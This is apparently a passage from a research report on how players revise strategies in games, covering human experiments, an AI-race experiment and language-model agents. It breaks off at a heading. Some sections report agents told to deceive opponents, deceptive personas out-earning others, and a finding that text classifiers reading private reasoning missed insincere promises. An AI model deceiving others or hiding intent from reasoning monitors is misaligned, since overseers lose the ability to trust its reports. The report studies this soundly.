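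Students sometimes switched strategies even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, which a pure imitator would never do. Defectors among defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time (1,400 cases), and cooperators among cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time (only 45 cases). Some of those cooperators may have been best responders, since defecting would have raised their payoff from €1.20 to €1.60. Best responding can't explain the defectors' switches, because they could expect to earn nothing by cooperating.

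These switches amount to a mutation rate of about 25%, while modellers often assume 1% or less. At 25%, the five developers in the earlier race would all be Safe only 19% of the time, compared with 86% at 1%.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed the same 400 students' decisions in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012). Spontaneous switching fell with experience, from about 45% at first to roughly 15% by the end. This switching was about as common among students who had new neighbours every round, so attempts to win over particular neighbours probably don't explain it.

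Grujić and colleagues also found that much of the apparent imitation was coincidence. Defectors almost always earned the most, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be copying the best-paid neighbour. The researchers kept everyone's choices but shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, which removes any real imitation. About 75% of the actual choices matched the imitation rule, and the shuffled data matched it almost as often. The small difference was statistically significant, so the students did imitate a little. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) puts the share of strategy changes that imitation doesn't explain at up to 38%, but the shuffling test suggests the true share is much larger.

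A rule that ignores payoffs described the students better. For students who had just cooperated, the fitted probability of cooperating again rises from 20% with no cooperating neighbours to 55% with four. For those who had just defected, the probability of cooperating falls slightly, from 22% to 14%. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) looked for a revision protocol that could produce moody conditional cooperation. Their simulated players each had a version of this rule and revised its parameters as they played. Under Fermi and proportional imitation, cooperation depended on how the players were connected, unlike in experiments, and one version of the rule usually took over. Under best response, everyone ended up defecting.

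Only reinforcement learning gave a stable result that resembled the human data, with about 30% cooperation. Players using it repeat actions that meet their aspirations and avoid those that fall short, so it is related to the aspiration rule that Foster and colleagues studied. The match is only qualitative and requires an aspiration level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

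### Imitation and best response in small markets

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor game for telling imitation from best response, because both usually lead to defection. Markets in which firms choose how much to produce are better, because firms that copy the most profitable rival produce more than best responders do, as Vega-Redondo showed.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, had 120 subjects run firms in four-firm markets for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Best responders should settle at a total output of 79.2, and imitators at 99. After the first period, a firm could change its output only with probability 2/3 each period, much like the players with alarm clocks in the theory. The five treatments differed in what subjects knew:

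| Knowledge of the market | Saw rivals' outputs and profits | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 82.6 |
| Full | Yes | 91.6 |
| Partial | Yes | 96.4 |
| None | No | 93.6 |
| None | Yes | 138.9 |

Subjects who knew only how the market worked came close to the best-response prediction. Output rose by 9 units when they also saw their rivals' results, although a best responder who already knows the total doesn't need them. When subjects had partial knowledge of the market, output was near the imitation prediction once Huck and colleagues had excluded one erratic group. But subjects who knew nothing about the market or their rivals also averaged 93.6 units, and they had nobody to imitate, so high output alone does not prove imitation. In the last treatment, subjects produced so much that they lost money in nearly every period.

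Individual choices show a mixture of rules. For subjects with full information, Huck and colleagues estimated how strongly subjects adjusted their output towards each possible target. The coefficient was 0.37 for the best response, 0.34 for the rivals' average output and only 0.11 for the output of the most profitable firm. Two thirds of these subjects moved towards the best response, but almost none reached it.

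Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, argue that whom people copy matters more than how they copy. In their experiment, 162 subjects played a three-firm market for 60 periods without knowing how profits depended on output. The computer reassigned opponents every period. Some subjects saw the results of their current opponents, others saw those of subjects in the same role in other markets, and a third group saw both. Copying one's opponents should raise each firm's output to the competitive level of 40. Copying subjects in other markets should lead to the Nash equilibrium of 30, because a firm that overproduces then earns less than the firms it is compared with.

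Average output was 33.0 for subjects who saw their opponents, 30.3 for those who saw the same role elsewhere and 31.7 for those who saw both. The order is as predicted, but 33.0 is far below 40 and also below the 37.7 that Apesteguia and colleagues got by simulating imitators who choose at random 20% of the time. Between 27% and 42% of choices, depending on the treatment, did not copy anyone the subject had observed. Only about 10% of subjects were nearly pure imitators. Subjects who did imitate were more likely to do so when the payoff gap was larger, which supports the general shape of the Fermi and proportional rules.

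Subjects copied the best-paid person in view 59% of the time when they saw their opponents, but only 48% of the time when they saw people in the same role in other markets. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* gives a reason to expect less imitation in the second case, since a strategy that works against one set of opponents may fail against another. The paper uses introspection dynamics instead of imitation. Han and colleagues' population of 100 resembles the second case, because a developer mostly copies companies that are racing someone else. A handful of leading companies that watch only each other are closer to the first.

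People also change their rule as they gain experience. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran markets of two or three firms for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. Subjects saw everyone's outputs and profits but not the profit formula. In the two-firm market, each firm earns 10 per period at the competitive output, 40 in the Nash equilibrium and 69 if both produce the minimum. Within 50 periods, output rose almost to the competitive level, as imitation predicts. After about 100 periods it began to fall, eventually dropping below the Nash equilibrium level. Pairs ended close to full collusion, and groups of three often moved much of the way toward it.

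Friedman and colleagues fitted several rules to different stages of play. Subjects stopped copying the most profitable firm. They began to match their rivals' output regardless of how profitable it was, to continue any change that had raised their own profit, and to reverse any change that had lowered it, but they never learned the best response.

Changes in how people revise their strategies are a problem for long-run predictions that assume a fixed rule. With a 1% mutation rate, five imitating developers take an average of 130 revisions each to get from all-Unsafe to all-Safe. Friedman and colleagues' subjects had abandoned imitation by that stage. But a company that reviews its safety policy every quarter would need 25 years to complete 100 revisions, so the experiment's early periods may be the better guide to what companies do.

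In *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend found that players did not imitate more in more demanding markets, although people might be expected to do so when a game is too complicated to work out. Players chose the best response less often in these markets, and many seemed disoriented.

A newer experiment separates copying from other ways of learning from people, which the market experiments could not do. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes a preregistered study of 606 subjects, who played alone or in groups of four or eight. Depending on the treatment, group members saw the others' actions, the information signals the others had received, or both. Subjects who saw only the signals had no actions to copy, so they had to draw their own conclusions.

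### The AI race experiment

Only one of these experiments concerns AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired online participants, who each played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6.

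The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it ended with probability 0.2, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

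These rules reward small amounts of risk-taking. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a rival plays Safe in all nine rounds. A single Unsafe move is enough to win the race, carries a 10% risk of setback, and earns about 99 units on average. Playing Safe throughout ties and earns 59, while playing Unsafe throughout earns 12.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 338 of them, who made 2,888 choices from the second round onwards:

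| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The data supported neither of the main preregistered predictions. Participants were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. Their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after the first results differed from their original model's predictions. Unsafe choices were significantly more common in this treatment than in the other two. However, they ran the treatments on different dates, and 69% of participants in the 10% treatment were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The differences between treatments are not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

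The better-known findings come from exploratory analysis. The clearest is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a participant who had just played Safe and was about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often overall than others, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is not quite significant (p = 0.057), so some of the association may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

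The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next (coefficient −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048), but the result is not significant if the regression leaves out participants' first-round choices. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated relationship was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Falling behind may well make people reckless, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

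### Fitting a Fermi chain to the race

Fernández Domingos and Han used the four-strategy version of the AI race model, with 100 players and Fermi imitation, to explain the results. Two of the strategies are conditional, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. A strategy's payoff against another is its average total over a whole race, and the stationary distribution gives the predicted share of Unsafe choices.

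They compared the predictions with the median share of Unsafe choices in each treatment. Their reference values were β = 2 and a mutation rate of 0.02. With the mutation rate fixed at 0.05, the best-fitting β was 0.01. At β = 2, a player has a 0.98 probability of copying someone who earned 2 units more. At β = 0.01, even a lead of 50 units, half the prize, raises the probability of copying only from 0.5 to 0.62.

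The model fits poorly under strong selection. It predicts very frequent Unsafe play until the maximum risk reaches about 60%, then a sudden drop almost to zero. The participants' choices barely differed between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Weak selection and more mutation flatten the predicted curve, so most of the change falls between 10% and 60%, as in the data.

Noise alone would bring the model close to these data. Each of the four strategies has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped, so if noise made players use all four equally often, exactly half of all choices would be Unsafe. The observed averages were between 56% and 64%. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the strategies partly in light of participants' behaviour, so a good fit is even weaker evidence for the revision protocol.

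The experiment also did not include the kind of revision the chain describes. In the model, players compare earnings from whole races and then copy strategies from others in the population. Real participants ran one race against one rival and never saw the results of other races. They did respond to their rival's moves, but in the model such responses are part of the two conditional strategies, which copy the rival's last move whatever it earned. The coefficient of 0.607 is therefore evidence for conditional strategies, not for Fermi imitation.

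Fernández Domingos and Han also calculated the game's Nash equilibria, which require no revision protocol, and found the same ordering of strategies. At a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, the equilibrium strategies are to play Unsafe always or to use the conditional strategy that starts with Unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is the conditional one that starts with Safe. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind. The player loses the prize but avoids the setback, and earns 16.6 on average. A player who matched the rival's Unsafe moves from the start would earn 6.8.

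There is still a reasonable case for the model. The equilibrium analysis alone predicts a jump between 60% and 90% that did not happen, so a noisy model does describe the participants better. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment because their revised model predicted a clearer difference there, and they found one. The fitted β is also not unreasonable. It is 0.5 per pound, while Traulsen and colleagues measured 1.20 per euro by watching people switch. Participants may also have brought habits to the experiment learned from watching others succeed or fail. The chain could describe that earlier learning, although nobody observed it.

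But those arguments support the model only as a summary of average behaviour, not as an account of how people revise their strategies. In the earlier two-strategy race, imitation and introspection give almost the same result with 100 developers but opposite results with two. A rule that fits well in a population of 100 could therefore be badly wrong when there are only a few companies.

Researchers could study which revision rule people use by controlling what players see. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* proposes experiments that vary the available information or record which information people ask for. For the AI race, small groups could play many races in a row, with rivals' total earnings shown to some groups and hidden from others. Hiding the earnings should change how players switch strategies if they imitate success, but should make little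 difference if they weigh only their own options.

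## How language-model agents revise strategies

Papers about language-model agents use "adaptation" for three processes. An agent may change its play during a conversation, as its prompt fills with the results of earlier rounds. A user may switch to an agent that performs better. A developer may retrain the agent's model.

| Process | Who revises | Closest revision protocol | Where the rule comes from |
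|---|---|---|---|
| Changing play within a conversation | The agent | Logit choice based on remembered play | A few studies estimate it from choices |
| Switching to another agent | The user | Fermi imitation | Researchers assume it |
| Retraining the model | The developer | None established | Largely unstudied |

To make most predictions about large populations of agents, researchers measure what agents earn against one another, then use a formula to determine who copies whom. Studies that estimate a rule from agents' actual choices are better evidence about how agents revise their strategies.

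### Estimating a rule from choices

Research on learning in games offers two standard candidates for how agents revise their strategies. Under reinforcement learning, a player repeats actions that have worked well. Under fictitious play, the player predicts the opponent's next move from past moves and chooses the best response. A third rule, experience-weighted attraction, combines the two. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compares all three with a model in which players reason about each other's reasoning.

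Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, make the most direct comparison. They placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a network, each with three neighbours. In every round, two neighbours each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Over 432 runs of 1,600 rounds, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared two ways of valuing a letter i:

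fictitious play: u(i) = 100 × b(i) − 50 × (1 − b(i))

reinforcement: u(i) = average points earned by choosing i, or 0 if the agent hasn't tried it

Here b(i) is the share of remembered encounters in which the partner chose i. The logit formula turns either set of values into probabilities, with a noise level fitted to each run.

Suppose an agent remembers three encounters. In the first, it chose M and its partner chose Y. In the second, both chose P. In the third, it chose P and its partner chose J. Under fictitious play, Y, P and J each have a value of 0, and every other letter has a value of −50. Under reinforcement, P has a value of 25, M has −50 and the rest have 0, so P is the single best choice.

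Fictitious play fit the agents' choices better at every memory length, and its advantage was largest when agents remembered only two encounters. The agents therefore behaved roughly like logit players who treat their recent partners as a sample of the population.

However, two features of the experiment favour this result. The prompt instructed agents to use the history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed, which is close to telling them to use fictitious play. And in a matching game, the best response is to choose the same letter as the partner. The fictitious play formula simplifies to 150 × b(i) − 50, so an agent that copied common letters without predicting anything would make the same choices. Testing agents in a game such as Hawk-Dove, where the best response to a move is the opposite move, could show whether they predict or copy.

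The rule also depends on memory length, which the designer controls. In the more decentralised networks, agents that remembered two encounters matched their partners 99.6% of the time by the end, compared with 85.2% for agents that remembered ten. An agent with a long memory holds on to conventions that its neighbours may already have dropped.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compares models' repeated choices between two options with the choices that three simple rules would produce. The rules are to pick whichever option paid best in the previous round, to pick the one with the best average so far, and to keep the current option until it fails to pay. None involves copying a rival. Overall, the models showed the same biases as people, such as giving too little weight to rare events, though to different extents.

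*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) derives update equations from agents' written reasoning and fits them to the agents' play. The updates depend on how far opponents depart from the cooperative level, whether the agent can see individual opponents, and how many rounds are left. None of the five protocols in this report's models includes the number of rounds left, although an agent that knows when a game ends has good reason to consider it.

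An agent's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it will do. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, told some agents to deceive their opponents. A text classifier given these agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at identifying whether they meant to keep a promise to cooperate. A classifier given the model's internal activations separated the two cases perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere.

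Noise in these rules may persist in better models, since it is not necessarily a weakness. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* examines four special cases of experience-weighted attraction, including a noisy form of fictitious play. In each case, evolution stops at a limited sensitivity to payoffs in some games. This is particularly common in games with more than one equilibrium, such as the stag hunt.

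### What agents do with a rival's strategy

If agents imitate success, they should copy agents with higher payoffs more often than those with lower payoffs. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compares how language models, people and two search algorithms explore a grid over 15 rounds. The default language-model agents copied others 77% of the time, while people did so 54% of the time. Copying was strongly correlated with higher payoffs among the algorithms (0.87 to 0.90), but the correlation was weaker for language models than for any other group.

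A copying rate of 77% is hard to reconcile with Fermi imitation of a randomly met player. When two players with different strategies meet, their probabilities of copying each other add up to 1, so copying averages 50% over such meetings, whatever the value of β. An agent that picks the best of several neighbours can copy more often, but then copying should be strongly linked to payoffs. The correlations don't establish whether it is, because they measure whether frequent copiers earn more, not whether agents choose well-paid rivals to copy.

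In the same experiment, the default agents all started near the same place because copies of one model made the same first guess. This is a different problem for population models, because the standard chain gets its new strategies from independent mutations. A hundred copies of one model may explore much less than a hundred players who mutate independently. The effect depends on the task, since the agents' first letters in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's game were close to uniformly random.

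Seeing a peer's results doesn't always help. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents could see a peer's last choice and its payoff. This helped a simple algorithm, but three language models earned 30% to 52% less reward per token of text. Part of that drop could come from longer texts rather than worse choices. The agents did not fail by copying poor options, so the problem must be something else in how they used the information.

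Agents in open-source games have more to copy, because each submits a program and can read the opponent's previous one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents based on the model Kimi K2 rewrite their programs over ten rounds of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and of a game about collecting coins. A second model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's last one and classed only 9.9% as unrelated. Agents with a cooperative goal mostly wrote defences against the opponent's program and occasionally imitated it. Agents with a deceptive goal made the most attempts to exploit it. This looks more like attempted best response than imitation, although the evidence rests on one model's classification of another's code.

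*When groups attract* (2026) instead asks six families of models which imitation rule they prefer. On average, they favoured a rule that uses information about both individuals and groups. The models may not act on this stated preference, since agents in the experiments above did not always use the information they had.

### Human-like averages from a different rule

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large networked Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with language models in place of people. Each agent saw its neighbours' last choices and payoffs. Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation, and most of the analysis uses that model.

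Llama 4 agents on a grid of 625 cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Individual behaviour matched less well. Cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across agents and 17 across people. After cooperating, agents and people with the same share of cooperating neighbours differed by an average of 39 percentage points in their chance of cooperating again. After defecting, the two groups responded in opposite directions to having more cooperating neighbours.

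Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the 39-point gap to 25 points, so the agents differ from people in more than their lower level of noise. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured responses to neighbours' actions but not to neighbours' payoffs, so the data do not show whether the agents imitated successful neighbours.

### Why β needs a payoff scale

Multiplying every payoff by a positive constant λ has the same effect on Fermi imitation as multiplying β by λ:

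1 / (1 + exp(−β × (λu(j) − λu(i)))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βλ) × (u(j) − u(i))))

Only the product βλ appears on the right-hand side. If β is 0.1 when a company's payoffs are measured in millions of dollars, it must be 0.0001 when they are measured in thousands to produce the same behaviour. A reader therefore needs to know the payoff scale to tell from β how strongly players respond to success. Logit choice also depends on the payoff scale, but there multiplying payoffs by λ is equivalent to dividing the noise level η by λ.

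Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by a factor λ that ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of five commercial models played against itself in five languages, with instructions to be cooperative or selfish, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. Rescaling leaves a game's best responses and equilibria unchanged, so a player who cares only about the stated payoffs and treats their size as a choice of unit should play the same way at every λ.

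Changing the scale of the payoffs changed how often all five models cooperated. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%. It mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the stakes rose, at rates between 44% and 68%, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less. The effect of the instructions also depended on the scale. With payoffs of at most 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

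Han, Huynh and colleagues compare these results with a Fermi chain with N = 100 and β = 0.1. Its players choose among always cooperating, always defecting, Tit for Tat and win-stay, lose-shift, which changes its move after a bad result. Scale affects behaviour in both the chain and the models, and Qwen3's small decline in cooperation is in the same direction as the chain's. Otherwise the results differ. As λ rises, selection in the chain strengthens until nearly all players always defect. From λ = 0.25 upwards, unconditional defection makes up 45% to 100% of the chain's population, but only 26% to 31% of the models' games resemble it. None of 80 combinations of the chain's parameters reproduces the overall direction of the models' behaviour.

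This does not refute Fermi imitation, because players never saw other pairs' results and so could not copy successful strategies from a wider population. The same was true in the AI race experiment with people. The comparison does show that a chain's response to higher stakes is not a reliable forecast for these agents. The chain's four strategies also describe the agents' play only loosely, since about 95% of the games labelled Tit for Tat did not match any of the four exactly.

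Within the games, the models' next move depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. Inertia could explain this, but so could fixed differences between agents. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, every agent repeats its last move without reacting to anything. The models played under contrasting instructions, so such differences probably explain some of the apparent persistence.

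### Users who copy each other's assistants

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), users revise their strategies by choosing a different assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three games under two attitudes, Selfish and Collective, and then turned them into code. The code can respond to events within a game, but the model never rewrites it.

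The population has N = 512 users, who play in groups of 4 or 64. In every generation, each user plays four games of 20 rounds, then meets one random user and applies Fermi imitation with β = 1. A user who imitates copies the other's model and attitude and receives a new strategy of that type. The model and attitude also each mutate with probability 0.25%.

The public goods game works as before, with contributions doubled. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

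| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Small groups help Collective users because some of these groups consist only of them. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four is entirely Collective, while a group of 64 practically never is. Members of all-Collective groups earn well, and others copy them.

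Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before applying β. At β = 1, even a user with the lowest possible payoff copies one with the highest only 73% of the time, compared with 98% at β = 4. They also tried β = 0.25 and β = 4. In groups of 64, the Collective share in the public goods game fell from 23% to 4% as β rose, and welfare stayed low throughout.

The rescaling also makes the strength of selection at β = 1 depend on group size. In the public goods game, a free-rider earns 1 more per round than a contributor in the same group. The possible payoffs span 2 points in a group of four and about 2.94 in a group of 64, so rescaling turns this advantage into 0.5 in the smaller group and 0.34 in the larger one. Selection is therefore weaker in the larger groups, so stronger selection does not explain the collapse of cooperation there.

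No real users took part in this work. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and they present its results as the direction of selection, not as a forecast. The timescale is another reason for caution, since 2,000 generations would take about 167 years if users reconsidered their assistant once a month.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found a more hopeful result in a smaller population. Four recent models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and 12 agents then evolved under a Moran process until all had the same attitude. With four agents of each attitude at the start, cooperation was the most common outcome for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and aggression was not the most common for any of them.

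Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the selection rule explains the contrast with Willis and colleagues. The number of players in each game seems a more likely explanation. In a two-player game, an agent can punish the one opponent who defects, while in a group of 64 it can only stop contributing, which hurts everyone. Willis and colleagues' results also suggest this, because with population size held at 512 they find far more cooperation in groups of four than in larger ones.

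The Moran results also depend heavily on the starting mix. Zúñiga Bolívar ran a version that started with eight aggressive agents out of 12 and gave each move a 10% chance of flipping. Aggression won in 52% to 77% of runs, averaging about 65%, compared with the 67% expected if payoffs had no influence.

### Infinite populations of personas

Other studies replace the finite chain with the replicator equation, the mean dynamic of proportional imitation. The share of each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average:

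dx(i)/dt = x(i) × (payoff of i − average payoff)

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner apply the equation to the average payoffs of three kinds of Kimi K2 agent. The first simply maximises its payoff, the second does so without deceiving anyone, and the third deceives when that helps. In the coin game, the simple maximisers take over from every starting mix of the three. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the honest and deceptive types are both stable, and the starting mix determines which one takes over. The equation cannot show how often a small population would switch from one to the other.

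Tirapongprasert and colleagues use the same equation for neutral, deceptive and benevolent versions of the model Gemma 3. Pairs played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without messages. The researchers resampled the games 2,000 times to allow for sampling error. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the resampled cases and an all-deceptive one in 26%. With messages, the dynamics mostly led to an all-benevolent population, which was stable in 70% of the resampled cases.

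The agents changed their play within these games. Messages raised from 9% to 22% the chance that a neutral agent would return to cooperation after mutual defection. But no agent changed its persona, and persona is the only thing that changes in the equation.

The one payoff table that Tirapongprasert and colleagues print shows how much the infinite population matters. The payoffs are points per round for the persona in the row:

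| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The benevolent persona earns the most against every opponent, so it takes over under the replicator equation. In the exact Markov chain for five users who follow Fermi imitation with β = 1 and rare mutations, all five use the benevolent persona 50% of the time, the neutral one 33% and the deceptive one 18%. If payoffs from the same games are instead summed over the 30 rounds, the same β gives more than 99.9% all-benevolent.

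In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, one deceptive agent earned more than the three benevolent agents it played with. When the agents could send messages, the deceptive agent earned 7.13 per round and the others earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the figures were 3.76 and 2.14. A user who copied the highest earner would switch to the deceptive persona in either case, and the larger gap with messages would make switching more tempting.

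### Ranking agents with a Markov chain

α-Rank turns the finite-population chain into a method for evaluating agents. Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced it in 2019, before the current generation of language-model agents, for comparing game-playing programs. Average scores can mislead when agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. α-Rank instead asks how much of the time an imagined population would spend using each agent.

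To apply α-Rank to a symmetric game, an evaluator first measures the average payoff of every agent against every other. The evaluator then enters these payoffs into the small rare-mutation chain described earlier, with one state per agent instead of one per strategy, and ranks the agents by their shares of the chain's stationary distribution. The α in α-Rank is the selection intensity, written β here. If a game has different roles, such as attacker and defender, α-Rank uses one population per role, and each state specifies one agent per role.

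Take three agents and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A beats B in 90% of games, C beats A in 60%, and B beats C in 55%. When every game has one winner, the payoff gap between two agents is the same however many players use each. For an agent with a win rate w against the other, the gap is d = (w − 0.5) × N/(N − 1), and the fixation formula reduces to

fixation probability = (1 − exp(−βd)) / (1 − exp(−Nβd))

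The stationary shares are then:

| N | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| 5 | 1 | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 31% | 22% | 47% |
| 5 | 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50 | 1 | 32% | 9% | 58% |

Under weak selection, the ranking follows average win rates, which are 65% for A, 52.5% for C and 32.5% for B. Under stronger selection, an agent's share depends more on how long it lasts against the opponent that beats it. C loses to B only narrowly, so B needs many attempts to replace it, and C moves into first place. Raising N from 5 to 50 at β = 1 has the same effect. At β = 100, the better agent of any pair almost always takes over, so the margins of victory stop mattering and the three tie.

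The payoff scale also matters here. If an evaluator enters win rates as percentages instead of fractions, β = 1 has the same effect as β = 100 with fractions, and A's lead becomes a tie.

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend a selection intensity high enough that raising it further no longer changes the ranking. This removes one arbitrary choice but makes the ranking fragile when the payoffs are estimated from a limited number of games. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland and colleagues (2019) calculate how many games an evaluator needs for a reliable ranking. In the example, C has about a 13% chance of winning most of 100 games against B, even though B is the better player. If that happened, C would seem to beat both rivals, and its share under very strong selection would rise from a third to 100%.

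In *αα-Rank*, Yang and colleagues (2020) dispute the claim that α-Rank is tractable for large games. Its running time is polynomial in the number of combinations of strategies, but that number grows exponentially with the number of players. With ten agents available for each of six roles, there are a million combinations.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applies Fermi imitation with rare mutations to language models that play a collective risk game. It computes results for several population sizes N and selection intensities β, and describes the process as having finite selection intensity rather than as a ranking at infinite intensity. At the strongest selection intensities with N = 60 and N = 120, some transition probabilities were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, and the standard method appeared to find two solutions. Calculating with logarithms resolved the problem.

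None of these calculations uses data on anyone switching agents. This matters less for α-Rank than for a forecast, because α-Rank uses the imitation rule only to define a score. But an evaluator who reports the score should also report β, N and the unit of payoff, since each can change which agent ranks first.

### Retraining as revision

Retraining involves two decisions that need different models. The training algorithm changes how likely the language model is to produce each output, and the developer decides what the algorithm should reward.

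Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. The economists Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that a simple rule of this kind follows the replicator equation when each adjustment is very small. The shares in the equation are then one learner's probabilities of choosing each action, so the equation doesn't need a large population. It could describe some kinds of training better than it describes a few hundred users. But the rewards in training often come from human ratings or automatic tests rather than the payoffs of a game against rivals.

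A developer could also train a model to beat the agents already in use. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest combining their open-source games with policy-space response oracles, a method that repeatedly trains a new strategy against a mixture of existing ones. This would be close to best response, but they propose it for future experiments, not as a description of how companies work.

Comparisons between model versions show what retraining has changed. When the population starts balanced, Zúñiga Bolívar's results for Claude hardly differ between generations. Under the default prompt, cooperative strategies won 49% of runs with both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the population started with an aggressive majority, aggression won 36% of runs with the older model and 12% with the newer one. The corresponding figure fell from 66% with ChatGPT-4o to 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Ferraz de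 Arruda and colleagues found that versions of a model modified to weaken its safety training cooperated at different rates from the original. These comparisons establish that changes to a model affect its strategy, but not whether a developer was responding to a rival, to its users or to something unrelated to the game.

Retraining also violates the earlier finite chains' assumption that players revise one at a time. When a developer updates a widely used model, every agent that runs on it may change strategy on the same day. In a population like that of Willis and colleagues, with 512 users spread evenly over three models, one update could make about 170 users' agents change strategy at once, so the number of independent revisers would be closer to three than to 512.

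## What AI developers have done when rivals moved

AI companies publish their main safety policies, usually with a date and often with a reason for each change, which allows a rough check of the chain's assumptions. The chain assumes that imitators can see rivals' payoffs from a strategy, that the list of strategies stays the same, that players are interchangeable, and that they respond to a strategy's current payoff rather than the payoff they expect later. Companies write these documents partly for regulators, customers and critics, so a stated reason may not be the real one.

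### The spread of safety frameworks

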